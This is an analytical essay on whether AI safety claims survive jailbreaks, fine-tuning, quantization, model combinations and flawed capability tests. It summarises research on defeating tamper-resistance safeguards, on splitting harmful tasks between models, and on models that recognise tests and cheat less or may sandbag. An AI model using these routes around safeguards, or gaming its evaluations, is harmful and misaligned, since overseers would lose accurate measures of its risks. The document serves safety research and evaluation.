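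Zhu and colleagues' study is limited because it used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, tested only Anthropic's models, and included many jailbreaks that the current classifiers would block. The tax may also be higher on longer jobs. In a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks that required the model to use tools and direct other agents, the tax averaged 40%. But the jailbreaks were not well adapted to those tasks, so a better attacker might lose less.

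Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability. This seems right. A developer could still measure the loss for a particular model, jailbreak and task, but would have to repeat the measurement for each new model. The 2025 trial provided evidence about the models of that time, and a safety case that applied its result to Opus 4.6 would have been out of date.

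### A narrow jailbreak with large consequences

A claim about universal jailbreaks can be true without covering the jailbreak that causes trouble. In June 2026, the US government placed Anthropic's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export control. Anthropic suspended access because, as the law firm Steptoe explains, it would otherwise have needed licenses covering the foreign nationals who used the models, even those inside the United States. According to Anthropic, officials had pointed to a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that could get the model to find software vulnerabilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak against Mythos.

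This doesn't contradict the original argument for ignoring narrow jailbreaks, which was about novices who need help with many steps to build a weapon. That argument doesn't carry over easily to computer security, where a single serious vulnerability in widely used software can be valuable to someone who already knows how to exploit it.

After the models returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of the computer-security uses that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block. It also proposed a draft scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others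 on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

One advantage of the scale is that breadth is only part of the score, so a narrow jailbreak can still rank as serious. The score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

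### How much harder did attacks become?

The classifiers did make attacks harder. Anthropic says that when it first committed to this level of protection, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. In the public challenge, the four people who got the model to answer every question needed about 50 hours on average. Paid testers found only one universal jailbreak against the first design that judged answers together with their questions, and finding it took 100 hours.

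Evidence from outside the company supports the same conclusion. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though every system still failed eventually. Davies also found that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so the extra protection was concentrated in the areas developers had chosen to defend.

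The final design also adds only 3.5% as much computation as the original design did, and it refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A filter that stops most novices with so little added computation and so few refusals is well worth running. The tests support the claim that skilled people needed tens of hours of work to find a universal jailbreak, but not that a capable team with automated tools couldn't find one.

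Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that, with these safeguards in place, the risk of its models helping someone produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It also planned to keep monitoring for new, effective universal jailbreaks.

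## Does a claim about a model survive changes to the model or the system around it?

Most safety tests examine one version of a model running by itself. To rely on the result, a reader has to assume that people will use that version unmodified, with nothing alongside it that changes what it can do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can enforce much of this. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, work only because users can't switch them off. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can retrain the model, compress it, remove its filters or connect it to other software, and the developer can't recall the copies.

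Few developers seem to test whether their safety claims survive changes to the model or the system around it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports little sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed.

### Retraining

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A few rounds of adjustments to the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Several groups have therefore tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two of these safeguards within the limits that each safeguard's makers had set on the attacker.

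RepNoise is meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful answers. Its developers reported that a Llama 2 model protected this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software presented the examples in the same order every time, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the model, software, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and repeated the retraining five times. At two of the settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no protection.

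The other safeguard, TAR, trains a model against simulated retraining attacks to keep later retraining from giving it knowledge of weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as the first method to withstand rigorous attacks of this kind. The TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP, a four-option multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, which is the score expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the paper's attacks. In the original paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

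The original figures were accurate, but each described a single run. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts favor the attacker. If each run independently has a 40% chance of breaking a safeguard, a single test has a 60% chance of finding nothing, while an attacker who tries five times has a 92% chance of success. The operator of a chat service can limit the number of attempts, but nobody can do so when people have the model on their own computers.

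TAR's main result also hid a weakness by averaging over 28 "adversaries". Twenty of them were the same kind of retraining on the same data with different settings. Only two used a form of retraining that takes less compute and largely defeats TAR, as its developers had themselves found. An attacker can choose the method that works, so a safety claim needs to be based on the most successful attack rather than the average.

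The protection also made the model worse in ways that the original tests had not detected. An updated TAR model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored about 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the unprotected model.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, they might have counted models that agree to everything but are too damaged to help anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model assists with harmful requests, every model's most harmful result was above 0.74. Five of the 21 models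 had published defenses, including TAR.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers found that the best resist several hundred. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but the abstract of its conference version claims "hundreds of steps".

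*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get around its safeguards without changing the weights, and with less effort than retraining would take. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion.

### Claims that state how much retraining they cover

Makers of safes describe durability more modestly. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers can use the rating to decide whether 15 minutes of protection is enough for them.

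In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8–9% of all documents. They then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training.

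O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a large amount. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more. They think the harder part for an attacker would be getting good data, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make. They also say their tests give only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve.

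Whether filtering holds up depends on what data the attacker has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this with models trained on protein sequences. Filtering lowered a model's performance on viral proteins by 0.116 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 1. When the researchers retrained the filtered model on the withheld data, the gap disappeared.

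A stated amount of attack data can still mislead if the reader doesn't know what counts as defeating the safeguard. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone.

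The improvement is twentyfold, but 0.10 million tokens is roughly one novel, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi counted the safeguard as defeated when the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer exam questions about biological threats. The models also differed in size and training. These figures therefore don't show that one filter is 3,000 times stronger than the other, or that either would last as long on a much larger model.

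When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and asked how dangerous the model could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, data on harmful tasks and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

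Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in computer security and in biology, where it could browse the web. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one biology test and did worse on the others. It completed none of the attacks in simulated computer networks unless it had hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this retraining did not bring the model to "High" capability in either area. A model at that level could, for example, meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

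This claim suits an open-weight model much better than a claim about refusals does, because it already allows for the most obvious modification. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that any of these could have led them to underestimate the model. The claim also doesn't cover an attacker with a better method or a bigger budget than they assumed.

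### Knowledge that is hidden, and compressed copies

RepNoise and TAR are among the methods that try to make a trained model "unlearn" something. Qi and colleagues propose checking whether the model has unlearned it by retraining the model on material that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the knowledge comes back, it was not fully removed.

Both safeguards failed. The RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions after retraining on 100 harmless examples. The TAR model regained much of its WMDP score after retraining on text its developers had chosen as material the model should retain. An early version of TAR rose from 25% to above 45% without retraining, when testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers instead of checking which option letter it ranked highest.

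O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar check, since their scores on biological threats didn't improve after retraining on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, quickly lost its effect in the same test. This suggests that a model that never learned something is in a different state from one that learned to hide it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports this with results on medical knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much retraining text as undoing a leading unlearning method, and undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as much.

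Compression can bring back hidden knowledge too. To run a large model on cheaper hardware, people often quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. Suppose neighboring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the compressed copy has the same weight it would have had without the unlearning. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities are especially vulnerable because they change the weights as little as possible.

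*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that, with such methods, models at full precision retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, which rose to 83% after compression to four bits. The tests used knowledge from news articles and books, so the figures may not carry over to knowledge about weapons. But compressing a model requires no special data, and someone may do it without intending to restore the lost knowledge.

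Somebody can also create such a difference on purpose. Szász and colleagues built a digit classifier to fail at one numerical precision, and it would pass any test that used only the other. Developers can deal with much of this problem by testing the compressed versions that people download, though they can't test every version that others will make.

### Several models at once

Even an unmodified model can contribute to harm that tests of that model alone would never show. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, consider an attacker who wants a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model with good refusal training won't write one, and a weak model will try but usually can't produce a working program. The attacker can give the strong model the difficult, harmless part and the weak model the easy, harmful part.

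Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 2% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the job between two copies of the same model hardly helped (3% for Llama and 0% for Opus), so the gain came from combining different models.

The gain depended on the pair. Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24% of the time alone, reached 50% with Opus. When the task was writing hacking scripts, the best single model working in one go succeeded 11% of the time and the best pair 22%. The test is weakened by its use of one language model to write the programming problems and another to judge the answers. Jones and colleagues also didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so an attacker might have done as well with one jailbroken model. But their result would still matter if jailbreaks became impossible,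 because the strong model in these experiments received only harmless requests.

Testing every combination of models is impractical. n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 models form 190, and a new release adds 20 more. Each new pair includes an older model that may have passed its tests long ago. A claim about the older model's contribution to misuse can therefore become false without any change to that model, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep re-testing a model for as long as it is in use.

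### Is safety a property of a model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that AI researchers, companies and policymakers widely assume that safety is a property of the model, and hardly ever state this assumption. Its main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of the email might only remind the reader of a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, such as in the software that scans incoming mail.

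McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Safety work on the most advanced AI models mostly assesses the model before anyone has chosen how it will be used.

The argument is convincing when the harm depends on a fact the model lacks, and the results on combined models strengthen it, but it is weaker in other cases. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and that developers have to judge case by case.

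Biology is probably the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that only a model that refuses all help with bioengineering is certain not to help a bioterrorist. That is true, but a safeguard can be useful without being certain to work. Anthropic's classifiers hinder weapons-related jailbreaks while refusing very little ordinary traffic, so software can evidently separate much dangerous biology from harmless biology.

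Claims that a model lacks an ability depend less on context than claims that it will refuse, because a model that can't solve a problem can't solve it for anyone, whatever their purpose. If a developer shows that a model stays below a dangerous level even with generous tools, information, retraining and help from other models, the claim also covers anyone with fewer resources. OpenAI took this approach when it tested gpt-oss. No such test exists for phishing emails, because the same output is harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

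A claim that a model can't do something applies only to the resources the test allowed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models couldn't answer many questions about biological threats from memory, but did well when given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the researchers' defenses withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Saying that such a model "lacks dangerous knowledge" may therefore be true of its weights but misleading when the model is part of an assistant with a search tool.

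O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from developing tendencies such as producing abusive text, which require no special knowledge.

The same ability can pose different risks in different settings. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their retrained model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. Someone could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but probably not while trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

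### "No added risk" compared with what, and when?

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing models and other tools. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss alongside its claim about absolute capability. It found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. On a set of outside tests, the retrained gpt-oss averaged about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

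Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss special training but didn't retrain the rival models they compared it with. They therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with the rival models and, if anything, overestimated the risk that gpt-oss adds.

A claim about marginal risk depends on its date, because the best existing tool keeps improving. If each new open-weight model scores at most 4 points above the previous best, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but ten releases could raise the best score by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this accumulation and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

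An example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. In March 2024 they cited an analysis that found low marginal risk from using open models to find software vulnerabilities automatically. In July 2026, Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* described AI models as very effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and open models as already powerful enough for many attackers' purposes. The earlier finding may have been right for the models of its time, but it doesn't justify releasing a model now.

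The developer of a closed model may claim that its filters keep a dangerous ability away from the public, but this holds only while no open-weight model has that ability. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

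The lag for a particular danger may be longer or shorter than the lag on general benchmarks. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in computer security. Filters can still be worthwhile for a few months, since defenders can use the time to fix software or otherwise prepare. But a developer who relies on the lag should state which open-weight models it compared with its own and when, and repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

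## What do dangerous-capability tests assume?

A claim that a model can't do something usually rests on tests that the model failed. Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could cause serious harm acting by itself. If the model fails the tasks in these dangerous-capability tests, the developer may make an inability claim, which is a claim that the model is safe because it can't cause the harm. Google DeepMind's safety case, for instance, is based on inability.

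Testers can't let a model attempt the real harm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks meant to show whether it could do a dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers choose the routes by which the model could cause harm and design proxy tasks for each. They then try to get the model to do the tasks, which is called elicitation. If the model succeeds, the developer delays the release or deals with the risk first. If it fails, the developer infers that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

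### From failure to inability

That inference needs two premises:

1. If the model can cause the harm, it can do the proxy task.
2. If the model can do the proxy task, it will do it in the test.

Using a dangerous-capability test to rule out a harm depends on two premises, that causing the harm requires the tested skill and that a model with that skill will pass the test. Together they imply that a model that fails the test can't cause the harm. If the first premise is false, the model may have another way to cause the harm. If the second is false, the model may have the skill but have failed because the testers used it badly or because it wasn't doing its best.

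Premise 1 also limits how hard a proxy task can be, because a model that can't write an operating system may still be able to write malware. The best proxy tasks for showing inability are therefore no harder than causing the harm itself. But a strong model may pass them long before it is dangerous, and the developer then needs another argument for safety.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a similar difficulty in June 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that it couldn't use these tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged Mythos 5 probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model make poor choices on an open-ended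 research task, and both the test results and a little extra information from Anthropic fitted the trend of earlier models. METR's judgment may well be right, but it is based as much on that trend as on any failed test.

In practice, the premises hold only with some probability. Suppose that testers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A harmless model always fails the test, and a dangerous one fails with probability m, the test's miss rate. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous is

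> 0.2m ÷ (0.2m + 0.8).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and let m be the chance that a test misses the capability if the model has it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the capability falls to about 2.4% when m is 10%, but only to 11% when m is 50%. Without an estimate of m, readers can't tell how reassuring a failed test is. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the safety frameworks of five AI companies and found that none dealt adequately with such misses. They also object that several frameworks treat measured performance as an upper limit on what a model can do, when it is only a lower limit.

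### The ten assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, the proxy tasks are valid, and the elicitation is adequate. They think developers may be able to justify all three when the danger is misuse by people. Testers then need to find only the routes that malicious people would find, although that is a lot to ask if those people work for a government. Testers can also give themselves better access than the public has, such as a version of the model without safety training that they are free to retrain. (Publishing the model's weights removes most of this advantage.)

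The assumptions about proxies and elicitation are harder to justify for a system that might cause harm on its own initiative. It may notice routes to harm that no person has thought of, or use inhuman methods that don't require the tested skill. It may also deliberately underperform on the tests. Testers who worry about misuse can aim to get as much out of a model as an attacker would, but for autonomous systems they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone can currently justify these assumptions for such systems.

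Some models may be too dangerous even to create, because somebody could steal them or they could escape their developer's control. Developers therefore also test today's models for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Testing for precursors adds seven assumptions.

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Perhaps justifiable for misuse eventually, but not yet; not feasible for autonomous systems |
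| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| The dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
| Testers bring out the precursors fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Enough extra training separates the precursors from the dangerous abilities for testers to notice in time | Nobody can robustly justify this |
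| Testers track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps feasible, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record exists |

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify these assumptions. Their 2024 assessments are arguments, not measurements, but there is now some evidence on several of the assumptions.

### Routes to harm that nobody tests

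Developers have started to state the assumption about coverage. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is better than leaving the claim implicit because critics can now challenge it directly.

Such a claim is hard to support, however. Collman and colleagues distinguish between addressing all the important routes to catastrophe and addressing all the routes one knows of. Their example is Anthropic's March 2025 framework, in which the company promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model posed substantial risk. In the same document, the company left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, which is an honest reason for not having a test but isn't evidence that the risk is small.

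A developer can also narrow the routes to harm that its threshold covers. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He finds this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. A model that helped in some other way might not cross the threshold.

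### Do proxy tasks measure the right thing?

The broadest evidence on proxies comes from ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about what the test is supposed to measure.

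Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the test with a more realistic setting. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Some of these faults could make a dangerous model look safe. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, which can be hard for a model to produce. A model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong fails the test, even though an attacker wouldn't care about the format. Premise 1 is false for such a test because passing requires a skill that causing the harm doesn't. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring these side skills separately and letting the model retry.

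Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and the dangerous-capability tests that companies run may be better or worse. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. Still, the review gives reason not to assume that a proxy task is valid when its designers have offered no evidence that it is.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models do very well on written biology tests and beat experts on some. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether models also help beginners at a laboratory bench, in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants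 worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Five people in the internet group did so (6.6%), compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times it, so the true rate with models could have been as high as 17%.

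Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

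The choice of proxy matters here. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, an unprotected model helped novices significantly. But writing a plan takes no manual skill, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer who tested only planning would probably have overestimated how much these models help a beginner in the laboratory.

The trial's participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone and weren't allowed to study at home. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or teams, and none about the models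 of late 2026.

### First efforts and best efforts

In the novice trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and some barely used the models. The trial therefore underestimates what the model can do at best. This isn't a flaw if the claim is about how much a model helps typical novices, because their clumsiness is part of what the trial should measure.

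An evaluator's first attempt can find much less than a good one. Using the model's usual chat format brought back some of the weapons-related knowledge that the TAR safeguard seemed to have removed, and hijacking attacks developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked far more often than standard ones. An evaluator who tries only one set-up could therefore miss a great deal, though neither result measures how much current tests miss.

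*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of one of Anthropic's biology assessments, raises the concern that limited resources may have held down the model's score on a task on modeling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of one million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. The estimate is rough (wages alone would make it 6 to 15 times), and more computing might not have helped. But Anthropic could settle the matter by showing how the score changes as the allowance grows. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it reflects the budget more than the model's ability.

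Outside evaluators depend on what the developer gives them. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September using ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic. It found that the model did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research. METR published these observations in November and directed readers to a newer assessment, for which it had seen much more internal information.

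### Models that recognize a test

Even excellent elicitation can fail if the model doesn't cooperate. In automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behavior, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and had another model judge the results. The judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%.

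The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without an estimate, nobody knows how far or in which direction to adjust the results. The 43% is also not a rate of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). The audits examined the model's behavior, not its capabilities, and a model can recognize a test and still try its hardest.

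*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models faced a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a behavioral test. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The author calls the work very tentative, and it used only one task. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognizes could reveal only about a fifth of the cheating that would occur elsewhere.

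Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a particular web-search test and obtained the answers. This error is on the safe side for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging is the dangerous error, and it would be most likely to matter in models capable enough to do it well. In its August risk report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that they may have more than it believes and may recognize tests more often than it believes.

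### Anthropic's biology judgment on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The company already treats its recent models as having reached this level. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

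The novice trial is mainly evidence about CB-1, and only for models from mid-2025. It can't support a claim about CB-2, which involves different people, a different task and much stronger models.

By 2026, CB-2 judgments were getting harder. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 partly because the model still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

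In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger biology and computer-security safeguards, so the judgment matters for Fable too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

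However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited work that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

This supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 can't replace an expert. It is weaker support for the claim that the model can't help a team make a new weapon. By premise 1, the model's poor judgment rules out that harm only if the model has to do the judging, and the team may have people who can do it instead. Anthropic made the same distinction when it said Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could still significantly help such a team. Participants also reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, so the exercise may have understated the model's abilities.

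The evidence for these judgments also comes from few people. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that the model's expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the biology and chemistry conclusions, although it had done so for AI research.

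Mowshowitz also agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement crossed the threshold. But he thinks somebody will eventually get around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, through a later model or a later discovery about how to use one, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". His doubt concerns the early-warning assumption in Barnett and Thiergart's list. Anthropic's August risk report also mentions, in its section on misaligned models, that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

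Anthropic made at least four CB-2 judgments between June and November 2026. Testing this often helps if abilities grow steadily, but it helps less if someone finds a better way to use a model that has already passed. Mowshowitz also asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Unless Anthropic answers that before the next test, it will be hard to say what result would have counted against a claim that the model lacks the capability.

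## What did outside reviewers find in published AI safety cases?

By late 2026, Anthropic was basing its decisions about models on several kinds of evidence, including test scores, graders' opinions and comparisons with earlier models. A safety case explains how such evidence is supposed to support a decision, which anyone checking the decision needs to know. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a British defense standard's definition, which requires the argument to show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". By this definition, a safety case that doesn't specify both is incomplete.

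### Claims, arguments and evidence

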